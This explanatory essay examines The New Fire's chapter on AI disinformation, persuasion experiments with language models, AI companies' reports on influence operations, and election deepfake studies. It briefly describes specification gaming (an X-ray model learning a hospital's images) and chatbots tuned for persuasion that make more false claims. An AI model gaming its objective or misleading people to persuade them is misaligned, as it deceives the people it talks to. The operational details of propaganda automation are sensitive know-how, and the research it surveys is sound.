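# The New Fire by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie on AI, disinformation and democracy

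## What the book says about AI and disinformation

*The New Fire* is a book by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie about artificial intelligence (AI) and international politics. MIT Press published it on 8 March 2022 with the subtitle *War, Peace, and Democracy in the Age of AI*. One of its ten chapters, "Lying", is about disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose. Much of the book concerns machine learning, the branch of AI in which software finds patterns in large collections of examples instead of following rules written by a person, as older programs did. Buchanan and Imbrie argue that machine learning gives propagandists new tools and that democracies can still come out ahead.

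Buchanan and Imbrie came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology and national security. Buchanan had run its CyberAI Project and written *The Hacker and the State*, on cyberattacks in geopolitics. Imbrie, a senior fellow, had written *Power on the Precipice*, on the choices facing the United States abroad. When *The New Fire* came out, both were on leave in the Biden administration, Buchanan as an assistant director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Imbrie at the State Department. They had finished the book before taking those posts, and its Library of Congress number dates from 2021. The leading text generator at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nearly nine months after the book. Much of what Buchanan and Imbrie wrote about automated propaganda was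 therefore a forecast.

Disinformation differs from both misinformation and influence operations. Misinformation is false or misleading content spread without intent to deceive, such as a rumour passed on by someone who believes it. The philosopher Lee McIntyre makes the same distinction in his book *On Disinformation*, which Kirkus Reviews summarised in 2023. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shape opinion or behaviour, and its content may be true. For example, a government might use fake local accounts to circulate accurate but discouraging news before an election.

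### Sparks and camps

The book's title compares AI to fire. In *Forget robots taking jobs, these researchers compare AI to fire*, a summary of the book that Fast Company ran on 15 July 2022, Buchanan and Imbrie call the common comparison to electricity, which is everywhere, useful and safe, "far too rosy". Fire can warm a society or burn out of control, depending on how people manage it. An unchecked wildfire also accelerates, burning more in each second than in the one before, and they see similar growth in the ingredients of AI.

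Buchanan and Imbrie describe three "sparks" of AI: data, algorithms and computing power. Data are the examples a system learns from. An algorithm is a series of repeatable steps that leads from an input to an output, an idea they trace to the mathematicians of Babylon. Computing power comes from the chips that do the arithmetic. In training, the system makes a guess, such as the next word of a sentence. The algorithm measures the error, and a small adjustment to the system's internal numbers brings the next guess closer. More examples and more chips allow more rounds of this, and a better algorithm gets more out of each round. Once a company has trained a system to write fluent English, a propagandist can produce fluent text by typing an instruction, without having to train a system himself.

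Buchanan and Imbrie also sort the people around AI into three camps. Evangelists apply it to scientific problems and expect great benefits. Warriors, who work in governments, want an edge over rival nations. Cassandras focus on the ways AI can fail. James Voorhees, in his review of *The New Fire* for the national-security website The Cipher Brief, describes two of the camps more starkly, with evangelists who see no downside to well-managed AI and Cassandras who predict disaster. Imbrie has since said, in Bocconi University's *Humans Lead the 'AI Triad'*, an interview about the 2024 Italian edition, that the three views overlap in practice and are all legitimate.

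The chapters follow this scheme. Four, under the heading "Ignition", cover the sparks and the ways AI goes wrong. Four more, under "Fuel", cover what people do with it: "Inventing", "Killing", "Hacking" and "Lying". "Fear" and "Hope" close the book. "Lying" starts on page 183, directly after the chapter on cyberattacks, and takes up 28 pages, about a ninth of the main text. Its position fits the authors' training, since they treat propaganda chiefly as something states do to one another. The Fast Company summary also places disinformation under geopolitical competition, after autonomous weapons and hacking. It leaves out domestic politicians and commercial spammers, who can use the same tools.

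### What machine learning gives a propagandist

A propagandist needs an audience as well as a message, and on social media the size of that audience depends heavily on the recommendation algorithm, the software that decides which posts or videos each user sees. Typically it estimates how likely a user is to click on, share, answer or keep watching each post, combines the estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The score need not reflect whether a post is true, so a false story that makes people angry enough to share it can climb, and each share raises the software's estimate that the next user will react too.

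Voorhees writes that AI has been essential to the spread of platforms like Facebook and Twitter, and has enabled the misinformation, disinformation and loss of privacy that came with them. He does not say whether this is his own view or that of Buchanan and Imbrie, who leave recommendation algorithms out of their Fast Company summary. The jacket of *The New Fire* refers only in general terms to the "viral disinformation campaigns" that the three sparks fuel. Voorhees's causal claim is harder to establish than it looks, because false stories would also spread on a platform that showed posts in chronological order. The question is how much the ranking adds.

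Buchanan and Imbrie's discussion of AI failures suggests a mechanism. They warn that systems sometimes pursue a goal slightly different from the one their makers intended, and give the example of a program for spotting pneumonia in chest X-rays. One hospital had sicker patients than the others, and the program learned to recognise that hospital's images instead of the disease. Voorhees uses the term "specification gaming" for the wider fault, in which people state a task but leave out assumptions that a machine has no access to. A news feed is open to the same fault, because a company that wants contented users but measures clicks will get whatever produces clicks. Applying the X-ray example to news feeds is an inference, though a small one.

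Buchanan and Imbrie write that AI is "adept at writing disinformation". They are referring to language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write in response to instructions. A July 2022 essay on CSET's website describes one such model as using statistical patterns to predict the most probable sequence of words. The resulting text may be false, which is a serious defect for a journalist but not for a propagandist. The instructions also make targeting easy, since an operator can ask for one version of a message for churchgoers and another for trade unionists and have both within seconds.

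Buchanan and Imbrie's evidence is CSET's 2021 test of GPT-3. They say the messages exploited racial, religious and political differences in the United States and changed their targets' opinions. This is the strongest empirical claim in the summary, but the participants read the messages because researchers asked them to. People running a real campaign have to reach readers and hold their attention against everything else on the screen.

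The summary contains nothing about money, but a human-machine team, in which a person instructs a language model and then selects or edits what it writes, might save money even if the model often writes badly. Suppose that a propagandist needs ten minutes to write a message and twenty seconds to read a draft, and that one draft in ten is usable. He then spends 200 seconds reading for each usable message, a third of the time he would need to write it. In general, if reading a draft takes time *r*, writing a message takes time *w*, and a share *p* of the drafts is good enough, the team saves labour whenever *r*/*p* is smaller than *w*. With these invented figures, the propagandist would do better alone only if the model failed more than 29 times in 30. This calculation leaves out the price of the software and the work of running accounts and finding an audience, which may well be the larger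 expense.

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. In their history of algorithms, Buchanan and Imbrie credit the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace with the insight behind such media, that the numbers in a calculation can stand for images or sounds, so a machine can work on those too.

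They also write that generative adversarial networks, or GANs, broadened the idea of what machine learning could do. A GAN trains two programs against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator receives a mix of those images and real photographs and estimates the probability that each is real. After every round, the training procedure adjusts the discriminator to sort better and the generator to produce images that get higher estimates. If training goes well, the discriminator ends up guessing, with estimates near 50 per cent for everything. In the same way, forgers who get hold of deepfake-detection software can train their own generators against it.

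After the propaganda test, Buchanan and Imbrie add that, "maybe worse still", theorists worry about deepfake videos that could undermine the notion of truth itself. Attributing the worry to theorists is a hedge, and a sensible one for 2022. Deepfakes raise two separate harms. Viewers may believe a forgery, or they may stop believing genuine recordings because they know that forgeries exist. The second harm needs no forgery, and it produces the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. A politician caught on tape can call the tape a deepfake. Voorhees expects more realistic deepfakes to make the existing problems worse, and adds, "Solutions are not obvious."

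### Whether autocracies gain more

Disinformation matters to the whole book's argument because Buchanan and Imbrie set out to rebut the belief that AI will favour dictators. As they describe it, the belief is roughly that autocrats, unhindered by ethical scruples, can crush dissent at home with automated surveillance and race ahead with AI weapons abroad while democracies argue. One case in the book seems to support this. When Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for military AI, it met opposition to working with the armed forces. Voorhees, recounting the episode, points out that the Chinese Communist Party can compel any company to work with the state.

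An autocracy can close its own channels of information and still spread propaganda through the open channels of its rivals. McIntyre, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, says that in a society with a free press "disinformation is the new censorship." A propagandist who cannot silence the press can try to make people doubt it. John Ringquist (2024), in his review of *The New Fire* for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, observes that China and Russia have already shown they are willing to exploit the openness of American democracy in ways that corrode faith in leaders and sow discord.

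Buchanan and Imbrie call the pessimistic view "too fatalistic". They argue that the age of AI is young and its outcome "far from preordained". They are confident because democracies can agree on norms for the use of AI, can bring it into their armed forces and intelligence agencies without giving up their values, and have the more inventive economies. These reasons are a respectable answer on weapons or industrial strength, but they contain hardly anything about propaganda, and a country may lead the world in AI research and still have voters who cannot tell which videos are real.

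In the Bocconi interview, Imbrie named some remedies, including media literacy and what amount to provenance labels, which show where a piece of media came from and whether AI made it. He was also hopeful more broadly because democracies can correct their mistakes, since they answer to their citizens and draw on many points of view. But he called trust a vital element of self-government and warned that disinformation could undermine it. That warning complicates his hope, because voters can correct a government only if they roughly agree on what it has done, and disinformation attacks that agreement. The optimistic case therefore depends on democracies adapting faster than the damage accumulates.

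The line between democracies and autocracies is less clear than the debate implies. In July 2022, Democracy Digest relayed Buchanan and Imbrie's argument alongside a report on AI surveillance by the International Forum for Democratic Studies. The report found that companies based in democracies, as well as Chinese ones, were supplying surveillance tools to the world market, and that the risks extended to every type of government.

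Both reviewers liked the book's balance. Voorhees, a cybersecurity analyst, calls it a necessary corrective to an alarmist literature and finds its answers on autocracy and democracy even-handed. He is, if anything, more hopeful than the authors, because he thinks they understate the obstacles facing Xi Jinping, China's leader. But he considers some of their recommendations politically impractical, and he complains that the chapter on hacking dwells on attackers and describes less defensive work than exists. Ringquist, an army officer who teaches at a staff college, judges the material on hacking, machine learning and deception perhaps the most useful in the book. He reads it as a soldier, for what it suggests about deception in attack and about the staff, alliances and detection tools that a defence would need. He also highlights the book's recurring line that technology "shapes and is shaped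 by human choices and society". Both reviewers praise the book's framing and clarity, but neither asks how often propaganda changes anyone's mind, so their reviews add no evidence on persuasion.

### Five claims to test

1. Language models make propaganda cheaper. This is an inference from Buchanan and Imbrie's statement that AI is adept at writing disinformation. The measure is hours or money per usable message, with and without a model.
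2. Machine-written messages change opinions. Buchanan and Imbrie assert this on the strength of the 2021 test. It calls for a comparison between people who read such messages and similar people who did not.
3. Recommendation algorithms increase the spread of false content. The source is Voorhees. The useful comparison is between a ranked feed and an unranked one on the same platform.
4. Deepfakes reduce trust in genuine evidence. Buchanan and Imbrie report this as a worry of theorists. Proof would have to show people rejecting true recordings, which is a different thing from their falling for false ones.
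5. AI gives autocracies an advantage over open societies. Buchanan and Imbrie describe this view in order to reject it, so evidence of a lasting advantage would count against them. For disinformation, that means harm to open societies that their own defences fail to contain.

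## What experiments show about machine-written propaganda

### The 2021 test of GPT-3

Buchanan co-wrote *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a report on GPT-3 that CSET published in May 2021. OpenAI, which then admitted only vetted researchers, gave him and his colleagues free access to the model. They set it six tasks to test whether it could write the material a disinformation campaign needs, and CSET's summary includes a verdict on each.

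| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a short prompt, such as a headline | Did well, and consistently so after extra training |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten with a new slant | Did reasonably well in a small test |
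| Seeding | New stories in the manner of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory | Copied the style easily; effect on followers unknown |
| Wedging | Messages to divide people by race, religion or other group | Credible within minutes when a person helped, with stereotypes and racist language |
| Persuasion | Messages to change people's views, some tailored to their politics | Changed survey answers on two foreign-policy issues when a person helped |

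GPT-3 was weaker at writing longer texts. According to an interview with Andrew Lohn, a co-author, on CSET's website, the team gave it headlines from three newspapers and asked for an article in the style of each. GPT-3 scored only 52 per cent on the New York Times style, as judged by CSET's own software. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, did much better after further training on suitable examples. GPT-3 also made obvious mistakes. Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) reports that it called Donald Trump "Mayor Trump" in an article about a protest in Washington. After an editor had removed such mistakes, most of the CSET colleagues who read the article had trouble telling whether a person had written it.

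The researchers therefore gave more weight to human-machine teams than to GPT-3 alone. Buchanan saw scale as the main advantage, because an operator could test many versions of a message "and see what sticks", he said in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021).

The sixth task produced the evidence that *The New Fire* later relied on. GPT-3 wrote short statements on the withdrawal of American troops from Afghanistan and on sanctions against China, and people chose which ones to use. *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (Dunhill, 2021) puts the sample at 1,171 Americans. Respondents found the statements at least somewhat convincing 63 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of the time when a statement matched their existing views. On one issue, respondents who had read GPT-3's statements were 54 per cent more likely to agree with them. The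 result that drew most attention was that the percentage of respondents opposed to sanctions against China doubled after five short messages.

A doubling of opposition may be a modest shift, because its size depends on how many people were opposed to begin with. If 10 people in 100 oppose a policy, a doubling changes only ten answers. The published accounts of the China result also disagree. According to CSET's summary, opposition doubled, but Breaking Defense reports that the researchers said readers were 50 per cent more likely than the control group to oppose sanctions. If 20 per cent of the control group were opposed, for example, the figure among readers would be 40 per cent by the first account and 30 per cent by the second, and most readers would still not oppose sanctions. Some of the new opponents may also have had no view before they were surveyed.

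Micah Musser, a co-author, said there was a lot of uncertainty about the findings, including how long the effects would last. The survey also did not compare GPT-3 with a human propagandist.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with articles from real covert campaigns. They collected six articles that journalists and researchers had traced to campaigns probably aligned with the Russian or Iranian state. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, then had it write three versions.

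In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics and, as a control, gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything. The propagandist's main point won agreement from 24.4 per cent of people who had read no article, 47.4 per cent of those who had read the real propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who had read GPT-3's version. The real articles raised agreement by 23 percentage points and GPT-3's by 19.1, or 83 per cent as much.

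With a little human help, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the real propaganda. Two of the 18 failed to make the intended point, and excluding them raised agreement to 45.6 per cent, statistically no different from the result for the real propaganda. Better-written prompts brought it to 46.4 per cent. With better prompts and only the best of the three articles on each topic, it reached 52.7 per cent. That last figure overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because the researchers picked the best articles by their survey scores, and the top score of three is usually due partly to luck. The 18 drafts matter more for estimating the cost of propaganda, because 16 of them made the intended point, whereas the earlier labour calculation assumed that only one draft in ten would be usable.

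The effects look very large for a text of 150 to 300 words. The topics probably explain much of this, since few Americans have a settled opinion about questions such as who runs the oil-rich parts of Syria, and readers without an opinion can easily adopt the one they read. The real propaganda was also a weak standard of comparison, as only 38.7 per cent of its readers found it trustworthy. Goldstein and colleagues showed that by the end of 2021 a language model could nearly match the writers whom Russia and Iran were thought to be using.

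### Chatbots that argue

GPT-3 is now an old system, and recent research has moved from single articles to conversations, in which a chatbot can also answer objections. Static text can shift more settled opinions too. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 4,829 people and found that written messages from GPT-3-based models changed attitudes even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons.

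*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science* that December, is the largest study of such conversations. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in average final rating between people a model tried to persuade and a control group. It can't be compared directly with Goldstein's results because it is measured in points on the rating scale, while Goldstein's points are percentages of people.

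A conversation with GPT-4o moved ratings 41 per cent further than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 per cent. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Using personal details about the participant added less than half a point on average, which undercuts the common fear that AI propaganda will work by fitting each message to its reader. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. They saw no clear gain from conversation either, but Hackenburg's sample was far larger than those of the earlier studies that had missed this gain.

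Special training helped more than tailoring did. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This applies Buchanan's idea of trying variants, with software predicting which will work best. The method raised the effect of a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore does not need the most advanced model or permission from a company that might refuse.

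Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, because the video ran for only 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words across seven turns. Chen and colleagues also found that instructing a model to use information does not always make it more persuasive. The instruction cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7.

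### Against champion debaters

By 2026, AI models could out-persuade people who persuade competitively or professionally. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy questions. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The models beat ordinary survey workers by 8.2 points on a 100-point scale, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. They also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

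The debaters then got two sessions with a coaching tool, where they could practise against the AI and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost, by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests that a language model wins by writing more rather than by being especially eloquent.

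Persuading people with a large volume of information can reduce accuracy, as it did in the 2025 experiments. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all the models' claims as accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to pack in information lowered its accuracy from 78 per cent to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

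The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg's team told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a co-author, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the contest with the debaters, participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false (a correlation of 0.05). A propagandist can therefore mix in the falsehoods he wants people to believe without losing his audience.

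### How long it lasts and what people do

Most of the effect fades. A month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift remained. When participants in the later contest answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. That is a small change for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, but it might still matter in a close race if the conversation took place in the final week, or if people had many such conversations, which nobody has yet tested.

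Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation with a chatbot raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the correlation between a chatbot version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing was close to zero. The information strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

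Given that pattern, an influence operation can promote a protest or boycott by targeting sympathisers and ignoring opponents, and studies that measure only opinions would underestimate its effect. Signing takes only a minute, however, while voting or marching takes much more effort, so the pattern may not hold for them.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in Nature in December 2025, reports the experiments that come closest to elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. American voters had already heard a great deal about both candidates, so the chatbots probably had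 less to add. The researchers recorded the preferences that participants stated, but not how they voted.

### Denying the truth

All these studies test whether people come to believe what a machine writes. The liar's dividend works through disbelief, so testing it requires a different kind of experiment. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five such experiments with more than 15,000 American adults and published them in 2024 as *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, then read responses in which the politicians dismissed the stories as misinformation.

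The false denials of written reports won back more support than silence or an apology did. Denials of video mostly failed, and the false denials did not lower people's general trust in the media. So the liar's dividend exists, but in these experiments it had little to do with deepfakes, since politicians gained most by denying text, which anyone could always have made up. The results give only limited support to the theorists' worry in *The New Fire* that deepfakes will undermine the notion of truth. The experiments also predate cheap, convincing AI video, and viewers who have since seen a lot of it may be more willing to doubt a genuine recording.

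### Finding an audience

Like the 2021 test, the later persuasion experiments had a ready-made audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades them. A chatbot that is twice as convincing but reaches a tenth as many people has a fifth of the total effect. Goldstein has made a similar point about his own results in ISPR's *Study* (2024), warning against assuming that a campaign works because it uses AI.

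Participants also heard only one side. In an election the other party would reply, perhaps with an equally fluent chatbot, and their effects would presumably partly cancel out. Opponents can also attack the chatbot's credibility. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried over three rounds to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. However, the AI in Lin's study shifted participants' views even though, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, they knew it would try to persuade them, a warning that readers of a covert operation would not get.

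Software may take over some of the work of finding an audience. Researchers at the University of Southern California built a simulated social network in which language models played both the propagandists and the ordinary users. The propagandist agents learned to repeat and amplify one another's messages without a person directing each step. Agents that knew only which other accounts were on their side coordinated almost as closely as agents that could confer and vote. The newsletter writer endhitz, in *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo*, concludes that the need for human labour in such campaigns is "dissolving". That may be right about posting and coordinating, but the simulation is much weaker evidence about influence, because its audience was also software. The agents also did not have to open and maintain accounts on a real platform.

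In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues described a more ambitious form of machine-written propaganda in the Science article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a swarm as a large group of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, join existing communities and adjust to the reactions they get. They fear that a swarm could create a false appearance of consensus. Their article is a warning and does not measure a swarm's effect on real people. The persuasion experiments cannot show that effect either, because they test one message or conversation at a time, while a swarm would rely on the impression that everyone else already agrees.

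## What has been seen in real campaigns and elections

Much of what outsiders know about real machine-written campaigns comes from the companies whose models the campaigners used. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft employ investigators who look for misuse and publish some of the cases.

OpenAI and Anthropic rate each case on the Breakout Scale, which the analyst Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. In Category One, content stays in one community on one platform. Category Two content appears in several places but doesn't spread beyond the operation's own accounts, and in Category Three it starts to reach real people on several platforms. Category Four content crosses into mainstream media such as radio. In the top two categories, celebrities repeat the content, or it provokes a change of policy or a risk of violence. The scale measures how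 far a message travelled, which is weak evidence of whether anyone believed it.

### What the companies found in 2026

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude.

| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Work given to Claude | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking operative in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | Category Four |
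| Four people supplying Russian state media | Articles, screen captions, voiceover scripts | From about 2,000 views on Telegram to use on air |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals, fake personas, posts | Category Three |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Testimony for the UN, files on critics | Category Three |
| One person in Bangladesh, favouring a party out of power | Invented news for video | Category Three |
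| A French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Category Two |
| A Turkish technology company | Software to target Malaysian voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Category Two |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation of a real activist, social media posts | Category Two |
| One Kenyan operator | Tweets in batches of 50 | Category One |

Only some of these operators worked for states, though Buchanan and Imbrie mainly had state propagandists in mind. Two of the nine operations were commercial services, and others served domestic or exiled politicians. The French agency changed its political position to suit each client.

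Much of the activity was ordinary office work. In the Central African Republic, the operative used Claude to draft contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then to score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. The operator in Bangladesh automated more of the writing. His program, "fake_news_3.py", requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. He produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories aimed at villagers with limited literacy.

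High output did not bring a large audience. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of roughly 127 per site, and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. Most of the articles Anthropic examined drew little visible response. The Central African operation reached Category Four because it broadcast through an established radio station, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner had founded in 2017. Across the nine cases, genuine reach was widest where state media distributed the content.

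OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) mainly covers the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with an Israeli address and a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute, but they copied most of its scholarship from elsewhere on the internet, including 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked. According to Fortune (2026), one listed author didn't know the site was using her name until a reporter called. The institute denied that it was a sham. Its posts drew few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

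The widest-reaching operation OpenAI has come across relied little on AI. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how Russian operatives said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one event. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, in which they also took credit for events they had not caused.

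An Iranian operation exposed at the same time depended much more on a language model. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with small outlets around the world. They wrote their instructions in Persian and had ChatGPT revise the articles and draft the pitches to editors, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). The website Middle East Monitor published at least 21 of the articles. Another outlet, Daily Kos, was an easier target because anyone can post in its community section without review. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years ago.

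In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that influence operators had not yet gained any breakthrough capability from AI. By May, Google was describing a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models by hostile groups, although most of its evidence concerned hacking.

### What the companies cannot see

An AI company such as Anthropic can see someone plan an operation and draft its posts, but it depends on platforms, journalists and other researchers to learn what happens after the posts are published. Anthropic also stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low ratings partly reflect early detection.

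A company also sees only what people do with its own products. OpenAI (2025) found that operators increasingly use several companies' models, so each company may see only part of a campaign. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor because propagandists can download them and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't see the prompts or cut off access.

This gap probably matters most in China. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person had asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI later noted that this Chinese programme emphasises open-weight models run locally. So the people OpenAI catches may be unrepresentative,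 either because they are careless or because they prefer American software.

The companies also have interests of their own. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts from China. One blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other appeared to be connected to accounts that falsely claimed a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI builds data centres, so it has a stake in how people see critics of data centres. To its credit, it reported that the posts drew little or no engagement and that the operators were using existing public concerns.

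### One site before and after

The company reports don't compare the same operation with and without a language model, so they can't show what the model adds. *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 paper in PNAS Nexus by Morgan Wack, Linvill and other colleagues, makes that comparison for DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. At first its operators mostly copied articles from other publications. In September 2023 they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a chosen slant, and they sometimes left parts of their instructions to the model in the published text.

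After the switch, the site's daily output more than doubled and its articles covered more subjects. To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed articles from both periods to 880 American adults. The articles produced with the model were about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones, even though professional journalists had written much of the earlier material.

The study still covers only one site, with no similar site that didn't use AI for comparison. The owners may have had other reasons to expand when they adopted AI, in which case some of the growth would have happened anyway. But the study is better evidence than any laboratory test that language models make propaganda cheaper, because the operators were spending their own money and chose to keep using the model.

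DCWeekly also shows why engagement per article can mislead. Its best-known story, published in late 2023, was a fabricated report that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts for $75 million. Members of the US Congress repeated it during the debate over aid to Ukraine. The hundreds of routine articles around it were there to make the site look like a newspaper, and few people needed to read them, so averaging readership across all the articles would have understated the site's influence.

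### GoLaxy's plans

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published findings from about 400 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company linked to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system that collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles of individuals, and writes messages tailored to each, using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. GoLaxy had compiled files on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

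The files are evidence of what GoLaxy collected and intended. According to the documents, the company had also worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and around Taiwan's 2024 election, but it may have exaggerated its achievements to impress clients, as the Russian operatives did in their reports. The documents do not show a campaign against Americans, and GoLaxy denied running bot networks or profiling people psychologically. Personal details hardly helped the chatbots in Hackenburg's experiments, so the profiles may be more useful for surveillance, or for choosing whom to approach, than for wording a message.

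### Elections

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, looked for AI-made falsehoods that went viral during elections in 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries holding national votes. It confirmed 16 during the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, although many commentators had expected large numbers of deepfakes that year. It found no evidence that AI content had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election.

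In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a database kept by the magazine Wired. In half of the 78 cases, nobody had meant to deceive. Some Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from arrest. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the people who did mean to deceive could have made similar content cheaply without AI, by editing a photograph or putting a false caption on a real video. This fits a forecast Microsoft made in spring 2024, in *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start*, that crude edits and fake audio would succeed more often than elaborate video.

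Both counts cover only the fakes that somebody noticed. A private audio message in a language with few fact-checkers is much less likely to enter a database than a fake video of an American president.

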